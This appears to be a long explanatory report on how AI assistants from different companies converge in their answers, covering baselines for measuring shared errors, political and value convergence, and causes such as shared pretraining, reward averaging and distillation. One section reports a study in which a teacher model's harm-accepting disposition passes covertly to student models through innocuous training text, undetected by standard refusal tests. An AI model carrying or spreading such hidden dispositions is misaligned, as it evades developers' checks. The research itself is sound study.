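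Monoculture may still be real even when hard questions seem to explain why models fail together. Nobody knows in advance which questions are hard for a language model, so the analyst has to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes. Suppose three assistants all fail the same 10 questions out of 100. An analyst who studies only those three will conclude that the 10 questions are hard and that this fully explains the shared failures. If a dozen unrelated models then answer most of the 10 correctly, the failures start to look like a blind spot shared by the three assistants.

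Jo and colleagues found that the estimated excess correlation among a group of models can depend on which other models are in the analysis. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the excess correlation was little more than noise, although the models probably share much of their design and training data. As the researchers added models from other companies, the estimated correlation among OpenAI's models rose, even though those models' answers had not changed. Similarly, 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes seemed independent until the analysis included other kinds of program.

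Similarity within a group of models can therefore be hard to detect by comparing only those models. Someone who compared only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would struggle to find errors that all three share, because the comparison would include no source with the correct answer.

### Why no baseline is neutral

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. The baseline can give each question a hidden property: the list of models that will answer it correctly. Given that list, every model's result is fixed, so no correlation remains. Three models have only eight possible lists, so eight kinds of question are enough to make any set of their results look independent, even if the three models are copies of each other.

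Nobody would choose that baseline on purpose, but analysts can gradually end up close to it. As Jo and colleagues added dimensions of ability to their own baseline, up to 64, the unexplained correlation fell towards zero. A baseline that fits the data better is therefore not necessarily a better baseline. The analyst has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement the baseline should allow for, and defend that choice. Most people would accept allowing for agreement that arises because a question is easy. Whether to allow for agreement that arises because the models learned from the same archive of web pages depends on what the analyst is trying to find out.

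Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines and investigating if the results differ, which they did for the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to work. The Hugging Face results were clearer. When the researchers used two dimensions of ability, the models formed two clusters. These matched the models' origins, such as a common contributor or model family, and did not match types of question, so specialisation in mathematics or reading, for example, would not explain them. The researchers conclude that these models show some monoculture.

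The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* was also about a baseline, since Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the comparison with answers to unrelated requests. Jo and colleagues think their argument extends to free text, but say it is unclear what a suitable baseline would be there.

### When sameness is unwanted

Agreement that exceeds every baseline may still be harmless. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight categories by what would make two answers meaningfully different. The categories range from questions with a single correct answer, where no difference is wanted, to requests for advice or opinions, where answers can offer different views. In between, two solutions to a mathematics problem should reach the same result but can use different methods, and answers about history or society can offer different factual perspectives.

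When the woman asks about compulsory voting and turnout, every assistant should give her the same evidence, though they might emphasise different parts of it. When she asks about the fines, their answers count as different only if the views differ, so a new layout or a friendlier opening is not enough.

Jain and colleagues asked 22 people whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully. Half saw the definition for the relevant category, half relied on their own judgment, and the two groups largely agreed. Judgments from language models given the definitions correlated with the unguided group's majority verdicts at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings. All the pairs came from GPT-4o because the researchers were mainly interested in repetition within a single model. Their categories should be just as useful for comparing developers, because whether a difference matters to a reader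 doesn't depend on which company's model produced it.

### Baselines for contested questions

Accuracy baselines and the effective-number formula for dependent sources both fail on contested questions because nobody can measure the errors. An analyst therefore needs another standard for judging whether assistants agree too much. The main options are to compare the assistants' answers with the variety of views among people, or to check how well they cover the positions an informed person could defend.

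*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models with people on a task that has no correct answer, choosing the most important sentences in a web page. The human choices came from a platform where readers highlight passages for their own purposes, normally without seeing anyone else's highlights. The researchers asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences in 120 of the pages these readers had highlighted.

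On a typical page of 70 sentences, each reader or model selected 14. Two readers chose about 4 of the same sentences, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 chose almost 9. Some of this overlap occurs because readers and models all favor sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. After subtracting that part, the two readers shared 0.6 sentences more than expected and the two models shared 2.8 more. Those two models are unusually alike, but a typical pair from different companies still shared about 1.2 more than expected, roughly twice the human level. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did.

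The comparison isn't entirely even. All the models had the same instruction, whereas one reader may have been looking for a quotation and another for a recipe. The researchers also used each model's top choices but drew at random from everything a reader had marked. When they sampled the models' choices the same way, the gap between the two leading models and the readers halved. They deliberately chose readers without instructions because they reasoned that a common task makes people more alike too. That is reasonable, but so is giving people and models the same task, which would probably produce a smaller gap.

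The choice of human comparison group also matters. Parikh compared models' one-word answers with those of American undergraduates from around 2004. Across 14 categories, with one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. But when asked to name a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. By the human standard, the models were too varied on this question. Few people would want models to copy the students here, which suggests that human variety is a useful comparison but not always an ideal.

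For political and moral questions, researchers can use opinion surveys as their human standard. But Australians, who have to vote, may divide over compulsory voting quite differently from Americans, so the same three assistants could look diverse compared with people in one country and uniform compared with people in the other. A survey also records how many people hold each view, which is little evidence of whether the view deserves consideration.

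Coverage avoids that problem. The analyst lists the defensible positions and counts how many appear across all the assistants' answers, as in the childcare example. But people who disagree about compulsory voting may also disagree about which alternatives are worth listing.

The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 45% of a country's people want compulsory voting, 45% want voluntary voting, 5% want a tax credit for voters, and 5% want to choose legislators by lottery. Two people picked at random will share a position 41% of the time. If every assistant always explains all four positions equally, any two assistants will agree 100% of the time, far more often than people do, but no position is left out. If each answer instead argues for either compulsory or voluntary voting, chosen by coin toss, two answers will match 50% of the time. This is close to the human figure, but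 the answers never mention the tax credit or the lottery.

Coverage is the better standard for the range of views that reaches a population, because it shows that the tax credit is missing. Human answers are still valuable for writing the list of positions. An analyst who asked an assistant to write it would risk leaving out the same positions that the assistants leave out, and coverage would then wrongly appear complete.

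## Convergence on political, moral and other contested questions

Assistants can converge on a contested question by reaching the same position, framing the question in the same terms, selecting the same facts or leaving out the same options. Researchers have found some evidence of all four, and also of political differences between some assistants. Developers' neutrality tests look for a political lean in one model at a time, so they have a fair chance of detecting a shared position but are unlikely to detect a shared omission.

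### Six models and a Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, compared what six models wrote about the issues in Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They chose 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro or taxing meat, mostly from the online questionnaires that help Swedish voters find a party. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media posts. They worded every request three ways, giving no direction, calling the proposal a good idea, or calling it a bad one. The six models produced about 148,000 texts in total.

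Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified the texts. A text that gave only arguments for the proposal scored +2, a neutral or balanced one scored 0, and one that gave only arguments against it scored −2. A model's position on a proposal was its average score across the 77 tasks when the prompt favored neither side. The researchers have set aside 540 texts for people to classify as a check, but they haven't finished that work, so the scores currently depend on Gemini's classifications alone.

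Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral, whose developers are based in three countries, had very similar positions. Each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other five models. GPT ranked the proposals in much the same order (0.77), but its positions were weaker because it usually wrote balanced text. There were 77 proposals out of 107 on which most of GPT's texts were neutral, compared with 9 for Grok. Grok had the lowest average correlation, 0.63.

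No model clearly favoured a party. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, a large centre-left party, but the differences in distance were too small to be statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology summarised the result in the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Part of that result comes from how the researchers measured distance. The questionnaires record every party as mildly or completely agreeing or disagreeing with each proposal, never as neutral. A model that wrote balanced text about everything would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party stood for.

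The correlations of 0.8 are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Some proposals, such as investing in a gender-equal society, are easy to support, and a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro invites a favourable essay even if the request doesn't call the euro a good idea. None of the six models mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals have opposite political aims. So the models agree partly because they all tend to argue for whatever the prompt names. People given the same tasks might do much the same, but the study has no human comparison.

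American evidence points more clearly to a shared position. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), who devised the method that the Swedish study adapted, found in *IssueBench* that models' leanings were remarkably similar. On the issues that allowed a comparison with voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Because voters' opinions provide an outside standard, a single-model test could find this lean in each model, but researchers would have to compare models to learn that switching to another would not remove it.

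### Political differences between assistants

Grok is the clearest exception. These are some of the proposals on which its position differed most from the average of the other five models in the Swedish study:

| Proposal | Grok | Other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
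| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

Grok was more conservative on all five. It opposed a third legal gender and supported repealing the existing law, so a simple habit of agreeing with the prompt cannot explain its answers. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, says in the Chalmers press release that most developers seem to want fairly neutral and inoffensive texts, whereas Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views. Developers can evidently make an assistant differ from the others if they want to.

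As in the childcare example, an assistant that leans one way can still widen the range of views available across all assistants. A neutrality test would correctly detect Grok's lean, but if xAI trained Grok to match the others, its balance score might improve while the public heard a narrower range of views.

The averages also make the models' positions look more fixed than they are. Of Grok's 77 responses on a third legal gender, 12 were wholly or mostly in favour, 37 wholly or mostly against, 25 neutral and 3 refusals. All six models usually argued for either side on request. They complied with 83% to 93% of requests that called a proposal a good idea, and with at least 97% of those that called it a bad one. Differences between the models therefore matter most to people who ask about an issue without saying which side they want argued.

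Other comparisons have found more disagreement. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya, an assistant from the social network Gab, handled political questions very differently, and that some had clearer partisan slants than others. This is compatible with the Swedish results, because switching from Claude to Grok can produce noticeably different political answers even if Claude and Gemini usually give similar ones.

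### Advice on how to vote

Shortly before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared voting advice from four well-known AI assistants with that of two established online voting guides. Its report, *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice* (2025), found that the assistants ranked one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. The two were the far-right PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats.

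According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. This would look fairly even in a test that only compared left with right, but voters closest to other parties lost out. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) notes that several parties, including the Christian democratic CDA, hardly appeared even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

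The four assistants seem to have shared the direction of their error more than its size. For one, the two parties took more than 80% of the top places, so its effective number of recommended parties was at most about 3. If the authority gave each assistant the same number of cases, the average for the other three was about 48%. The authority did not think anyone had built the bias in deliberately. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that the authority blamed the way the assistants work.

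Voting advice is unusual among political topics because it has something close to a right answer, the party whose published positions best match the voter's own. The authority could therefore catch the problem by checking each assistant against the voting guides, without comparing the assistants with each other. Comparing them also shows that if a voter had asked a second assistant, it might well have made the same mistake.

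Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues in Denmark reached a similar conclusion after using a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election to test several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that all the most popular assistants tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, and that they were politically centrist or left of centre. The Swedish study found no significant party preference, but it looked for one in essays and posts on separate issues. An assistant could write fairly balanced essays and still name the same few parties when asked for a recommendation.

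### Favouring the existing policy

Chatbots can share a bias that is neither left-wing nor right-wing. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, wrote pairs of policy dilemmas that differed only in which option was already in place. In one pair, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The assistant advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same assistant advises keeping it.

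The researchers used 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They ran each scenario with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six assistants. On average, the assistants backed the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Average support across the two versions was 52%, so the assistants were almost evenly divided over the plans themselves.

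The choice of assistant accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the advice, although the assistants may still have disagreed about particular scenarios. The researchers found the same pattern in two newer models, but saw no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating.

Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because people have made plans around them and changing them is disruptive. A rate that doubles when only the starting point changes is harder to justify. A simpler explanation may be that the assistant tends to say no to every proposed step, which would produce the same results. In the wind turbine example, it rejected whatever the staffer was thinking of doing.

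Research on moral dilemmas gives some support to this explanation. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models preferred inaction even more strongly than people do. The models' answers, unlike people's, also depended on whether a question was worded so that acting meant answering "yes" or "no". These patterns appeared across different models and kinds of dilemma.

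The Swedish models, by contrast, seemed to support whatever the prompt proposed. But those prompts asked for a piece of writing, while the Canadian ones asked for a decision. Models from different companies may share ways of responding to certain kinds of request more than they share political leanings. These shared ways of responding still affect the range of views the models offer collectively, because they determine which side most people hear when they ask in the usual way.

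A left-right test could easily miss a preference for existing policies. If that preference extended to compulsory voting, assistants would tend to defend it to Australians, who have it, and advise Americans against introducing it. Across many issues and countries, they would look balanced because they defended left-wing and right-wing laws alike, but reformers of every kind would get less support. A single-model test could detect this by swapping which option is already in place, as Wynes and colleagues did. Anthropic's test swaps the political side of the request, and OpenAI's varies the request's slant and emotional charge.

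Assistants may also prefer small changes to large ones. Environmental Health News' *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarises an earlier study of four assistants and nine environmental issues. All four consistently proposed incremental solutions. They stressed the responsibility of governments and played down that of businesses and investors. The assistants converge largely in how they frame the problem, because treating pollution as a job for governments narrows the choice of remedies before any are considered.

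### Values in everyday answers

Assistants also express values when the subject isn't political. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, an assistant might reply that it hopes their faith will bring them strength, or that healing takes time. Both replies are kind, but they suit different people.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used 60 everyday prompts of this sort to study 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose a favourite from four answers to each. One answer was a Llama model's ordinary reply, and the researchers selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

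The main analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first.

In every country, people's average preferences clustered around balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 models, and in English all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values. But 59% of people preferred answers that were more traditional, more focused on security, or both, than any model typically gave.

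That figure may exaggerate the gap. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the balanced one and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, so an answer that was only slightly more secular could count as fully secular. But this coarse scale doesn't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The language of the question therefore matters as well as the choice of assistant.

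Asking the same model again in English did not help much. A set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time, on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. But the models could write such answers, and when the researchers asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values in a single reply, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

A developer could detect this lean in its own model by comparing the model's answers with people's preferences, as Zhang and colleagues did. But the usual political tests would probably miss it, because they compare answers to left-wing and right-wing versions of a prompt, and a message about grief has no such versions.

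### Deciding what is reasonable

The law often requires people to judge what is "reasonable" without giving a number. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 500 people and to 26 models from six developers. One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. They asked half the people for a reasonable figure and the other half for an ideal one. They asked the models for reasonable figures, and the models answered each question 20 times without explaining their reasoning.

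When asked how much notice a landlord should give, the models almost always said 24 hours. Their answers also clustered around $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, while people's answers varied widely. The law leaves such questions open so that the answer can depend on the circumstances, but the models answered as if there were a fixed rule. A reader who saw only one model's answer of 24 hours would find nothing wrong with it.

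The models varied less than people on 13 of the 22 questions for which the researchers report the typical distance from the median answer. They varied as much as people on 4 and more on 5, including how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal. Wenger's earlier work with Kenett found a more consistent gap between models and people on creativity tests.

On some questions the models' answers were also more favourable to governments and companies than people's were:

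| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Time an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Time the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

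Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco nevertheless conclude that the models broadly track human judgment and that no typical answer is wildly different from people's. This seems fair for most of the questions, though the models' 90 days of detention is far from people's 10. That answer may reflect US law, which sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order. If so, it shows existing practice more than a leaning toward the government. The researchers did not design the questions to detect political leanings and treat this result as preliminary.

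Comparing one model with people would show that it allows longer detention than they would, but not that models from six companies give nearly the same notice period. Missing that similarity matters most if courts or tenants start checking one assistant's answer against another's, because agreement on 24 hours' notice would look like independent confirmation.

A possible case of this kind arose in April 2025, when the Trump administration announced tariffs that it described as a response to unfair trade imbalances. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* recounts that observers worked out the formula behind the tariffs and then found that several assistants gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. Several assistants could therefore have given an official the same bad advice. The match does not show that officials used an assistant, and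 someone who already knows the formula can word a question to produce it.

### The range of facts

People may reach different conclusions about nuclear weapons or free speech partly because they know different facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many distinct claims 27 models made about 155 topics. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests per topic, used another model to split the answers into individual claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. This produced about 70 million claims.

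To compare models, they calculated an effective number of claims:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims that belong to one group. Rare claims count for more than rare positions did in the childcare example.

In every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, newer models generally made a wider range of claims than older ones. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, or 18.7% higher, and the method probably understates the score for search. Giving models search results to draw on raised their average score from about 940 to about 1,600 in the researchers' statistical model. Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones.

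These scores describe each system separately, so they do not measure how far the systems overlap. Suppose a second assistant had the same score as GPT-5 and half the public used each. The pooled score would still be 2,621, below that of search, if both made exactly the same claims, but it would be 5,242, well above search, if they had no claims in common. Wright and colleagues found a shortfall within each system, but whether the public as a whole hears fewer facts depends on the overlap between systems, which they did not report. They tested models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, so the results do not cover Claude or Grok.

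They did find one gap that assistants may share. For topics tied to a particular country, they compared the models' English-language claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles significantly more for any of them. Someone who asks in English about a country's history is therefore likely to get the version English speakers tell, and that answer can still pass a test of political balance.

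### Options that go missing

The woman who asked about compulsory voting never heard that a state could reward people who vote instead of fining those who don't. *Narrowing the Horizon* looks for similar omissions in answers about climate change. The researchers asked 29 models for the best or most promising solution, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. For eight families of open models, they compared the finished versions with base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

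The finished models mentioned renewable energy far more often than the base models did. For the larger models, the odds of a mention were about 45 times as high, an increase that would raise a 10% rate of mentions to about 83%. The finished models mentioned nuclear power, social and political change, and alternative economic systems much less often.

The researchers also tested cheaper versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Llama. These models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the open models did, but they hardly ever mentioned alternative economic systems or social and political change. Asking the models to brainstorm first helped only a little.

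The wording of the prompts probably explains some of this. They asked for a "concrete" solution, sometimes in a single sentence, which leaves little room for a second idea and discourages talk of transforming society. A finished model also follows such instructions better than a base model, so it may have left out social change because the user seemed to want something else. A long answer to an open question might well mention social change. The results are therefore strongest for tasks that allow only one recommendation, because a topic that always ranks second never appears in those answers.

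The pattern was similar for questions about poverty and homelessness. The larger finished models mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often than the base models did, and reforms to pensions and landlord rules less often. Basic income and tougher rules for landlords both have much of their support on the left, so replacing one with the other would barely change a model's score on a left-right test.

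A developer could look for such omissions by checking its finished model against a list of topics drawn from its own base model. This would still count as a single-model test if the list was fixed in advance. But the developer could not tell from the result whether people were hearing about landlords from another assistant. Many people probably were not, because the same topics tended to become less common across eight families of models in this experiment.

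## Why separately built assistants converge

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could, without copying one another, have produced assistants that leave out the same argument about compulsory voting. They may have trained on much the same web pages, or rewarded whatever answers most people like. They may also have used text that other models wrote, relied on the same contractors or judges, or trained towards the same idea of balance. Researchers have good experimental evidence for some of these causes and hardly any for others.

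### Habits from pretraining

Models trained on overlapping text learn the same associations. English writers have compared time to a river far more often than to a sandwich, so a model that predicts the next word well will give "river" the higher probability after "time is a". Later training could turn this mild preference into a fixed one.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the stage at which models' answers become repetitive. They put the 100 everyday requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to four open models at each stage of post-training, collecting 50 answers per request. Two of the models were versions of Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and two were versions of OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from scratch. After supervised fine-tuning, when the models had only imitated example answers, the average similarity among a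 model's answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised the average only modestly. The requests with the most uniform answers after supervised fine-tuning were nearly the same as those with the most uniform answers at the end of post-training.

These figures compare each model with itself. When Qiu and colleagues compared models from the same two families with each other, the distance between them fell most at the next stage, preference training. Models may therefore begin to repeat themselves before some of the similarity between them develops.

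The repetition after fine-tuning could have come from the example answers, or the base model could have had it already. To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama 3.1 base model themselves. They used 950 general examples that didn't ask for a metaphor, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]" to teach the format. The 30 metaphors avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any images that might influence the results. For every topic except hope, the fine-tuned model favoured one image, which it could not have copied from the examples.

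They then added a single metaphor for each topic to the examples and trained the model again. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new outputs, depending on the topic. With the sixth most common image, the figure was only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up metaphors about food, which it had never produced for these topics. After training on an example comparing time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Changing this took five to seven copies of the food metaphor, whereas one copy was enough for the most plausible metaphor.

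Fortier and colleagues also tested base models with no post-training. When Llama simply had to complete a sentence introducing a metaphor about time, it used all sorts of images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's answer might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. These were the favourite images of three base models after that opening:

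| Topic | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | OLMo 3 (Allen Institute) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three models had the same favourite for doubt and for language, but each had a different one for nostalgia. This is good evidence that models from different companies are already somewhat similar before post-training, although it comes from five topics and fairly small models.

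The result is weaker evidence that shared web pages are the cause. People also compare doubt to a shadow, so two companies training on entirely separate English text might have got the same result. If so, buying different books to train on would not help much. Fortier and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and in their preliminary analysis an image's frequency in pretraining text did not by itself predict which image the assistants used most. The base models may also have been trained on a good deal of text by earlier assistants, in which case "Happy to help" could be eliciting those assistants' habits.

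Post-training still matters, because it affects which habit a model shows. The favourite image sometimes changed between the Llama base model, the researchers' fine-tuned version and Meta's finished one. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) introduced the term "generative monoculture" in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* and attributed it mostly to post-training. They found that models wrote only positive reviews of books that had received mixed ones, and that changing the prompt or the sampling settings was not enough to fix this.

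Both findings could be right. People who rate answers have little reason to prefer rivers to thieves, but may well prefer a friendly review to a harsh one. They may also prefer some political answers to others. In the experiment on climate solutions, base models mentioned social and political change much more often than the finished models did, so pretraining alone cannot explain that omission.

### Rewarding the average

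Post-training usually rewards answers according to how much people like them on average, and an average can hide the preferences of a large minority. Suppose 100 people give each of two answers about compulsory voting a score out of 10. Answer A weighs participation against personal freedom, and answer B discusses protest votes and rewards for voting.

| | Rating from 60 people | Rating from the other 40 | Average |
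|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Answer B | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |

A model that always gives A averages 6.8 points, while one that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 6.72. Training for the highest average therefore favours dropping B, which 40 people strongly prefer, for a gain of 0.08 points.

In practice, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the best compromise is

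new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(difference in average rating ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. With β at 0.2, the difference of 0.2 points makes the odds about 2.7 to 1, so the model gives A 73% of the time. With β at 0.05, the odds are about 55 to 1, and B all but disappears.

Two companies that ask the same public can both arrive at A without sharing any data. If each company asked only 10 people chosen at random, it would have a 63% chance of finding that A has the higher average, and the two companies would pick the same answer about 54% of the time. If each asked 1,000 people, they would agree about 94% of the time. More careful sampling would make the two assistants more alike. Real developers do not sample the public this way, and they give their raters different instructions, which should preserve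 some differences.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how training on an uneven mixture of opinions affects models. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and built 11 sets of training data in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then trained base models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute on these sets, using five combinations of methods.

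On questions the training data covered, the models generally became more one-sided than the data. For example, if 70% of the training answers were Democratic, the model would side with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either party. Models also leaned the same way on questions the training did not cover, but less strongly. The exaggeration was smaller when reinforcement learning came last than when preference training came last or when the models were trained by imitation alone. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so assistants that reason may be less prone to it.

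More imitation training on evenly divided data removed the models' lean, but preference training on the same data barely changed it.

This exaggeration makes rival assistants more alike only if their training data lean the same way. If most of one company's raters preferred A and most of another's preferred B, training would push the two assistants apart. Developers don't publish which way their raters lean. All 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study leaned towards secular and self-expression values in English. A common lean in the companies' preference data would explain this, but pretraining could too.

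### Learning from other models

Distillation can pass on a teacher model's dispositions along with its skills. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of an Alibaba model. One was more willing to accept a risk of harm to people for a business goal, and the other was more cautious. Both answered thousands of ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that both could solve. They then trained smaller models from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM on one teacher's answers or the other's.

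The training text contained no harmful requests or refusals, but the student models still shifted toward their teacher's level of caution. In workplace scenarios, IBM's Granite avoided the harmful option 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28% after learning from the other teacher. Later preference training made the students more cautious but didn't eliminate the difference. Standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so a developer that relied on them could have missed the change.

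Much of the effect came from about 2% of the positions in the text, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. The words at these positions were often ordinary ones, such as "how" or "rather". Excluding these positions from training cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23 percentage points to 10, but the gap between Alibaba's students only fell from 28 points to 20. A company that screened a competitor's answers for objectionable content would have little chance of noticing such differences.

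The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and Granite hardly changed. Liu and colleagues report a similar result for opinions, which passed from Llama teachers to students from other model families through training text with no opinion questions. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teachers a strong lean. Nobody has shown that a habit like leaving out the protest vote spreads through unrelated text, but a student trained on a teacher's answers about voting could copy the omission.

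Competitors distil one another's models. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had done this to some extent with OpenAI's, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). He told the court, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," according to TechRound. Yet xAI's Grok differed most from the other models in the Swedish election study, so a developer can distil a competitor's model to some extent and still give its own model different politics.

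Most of the other known cases involve Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and over 23 million to Moonshot.

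These campaigns mainly sought skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools, so they may have had little effect on answers about politics. DeepSeek may be an exception. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), lists question answering and creative writing among the abilities DeepSeek distilled, and GPT-4o among the models it used to train R1 and V3. This could help explain why DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o described iPhone cases in the same phrases. The details need some caution, because the advisory dates this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, in its list of source models.

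Some customers of one assistant were actually getting answers from another. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did something similar to some people who used its models through coding tools. Anyone who checked Claude's answer against Kimi's during that time may have been comparing two answers from Claude, much as farmers in 1970 bought the same vulnerable corn under different brand names.

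China's Ministry of Commerce calls the accusations baseless and says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw no evidence for the charge against that model. Anthropic and the agencies published their details two months later, and at the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs, but their accounts are specific and the agencies broadly agree with them.

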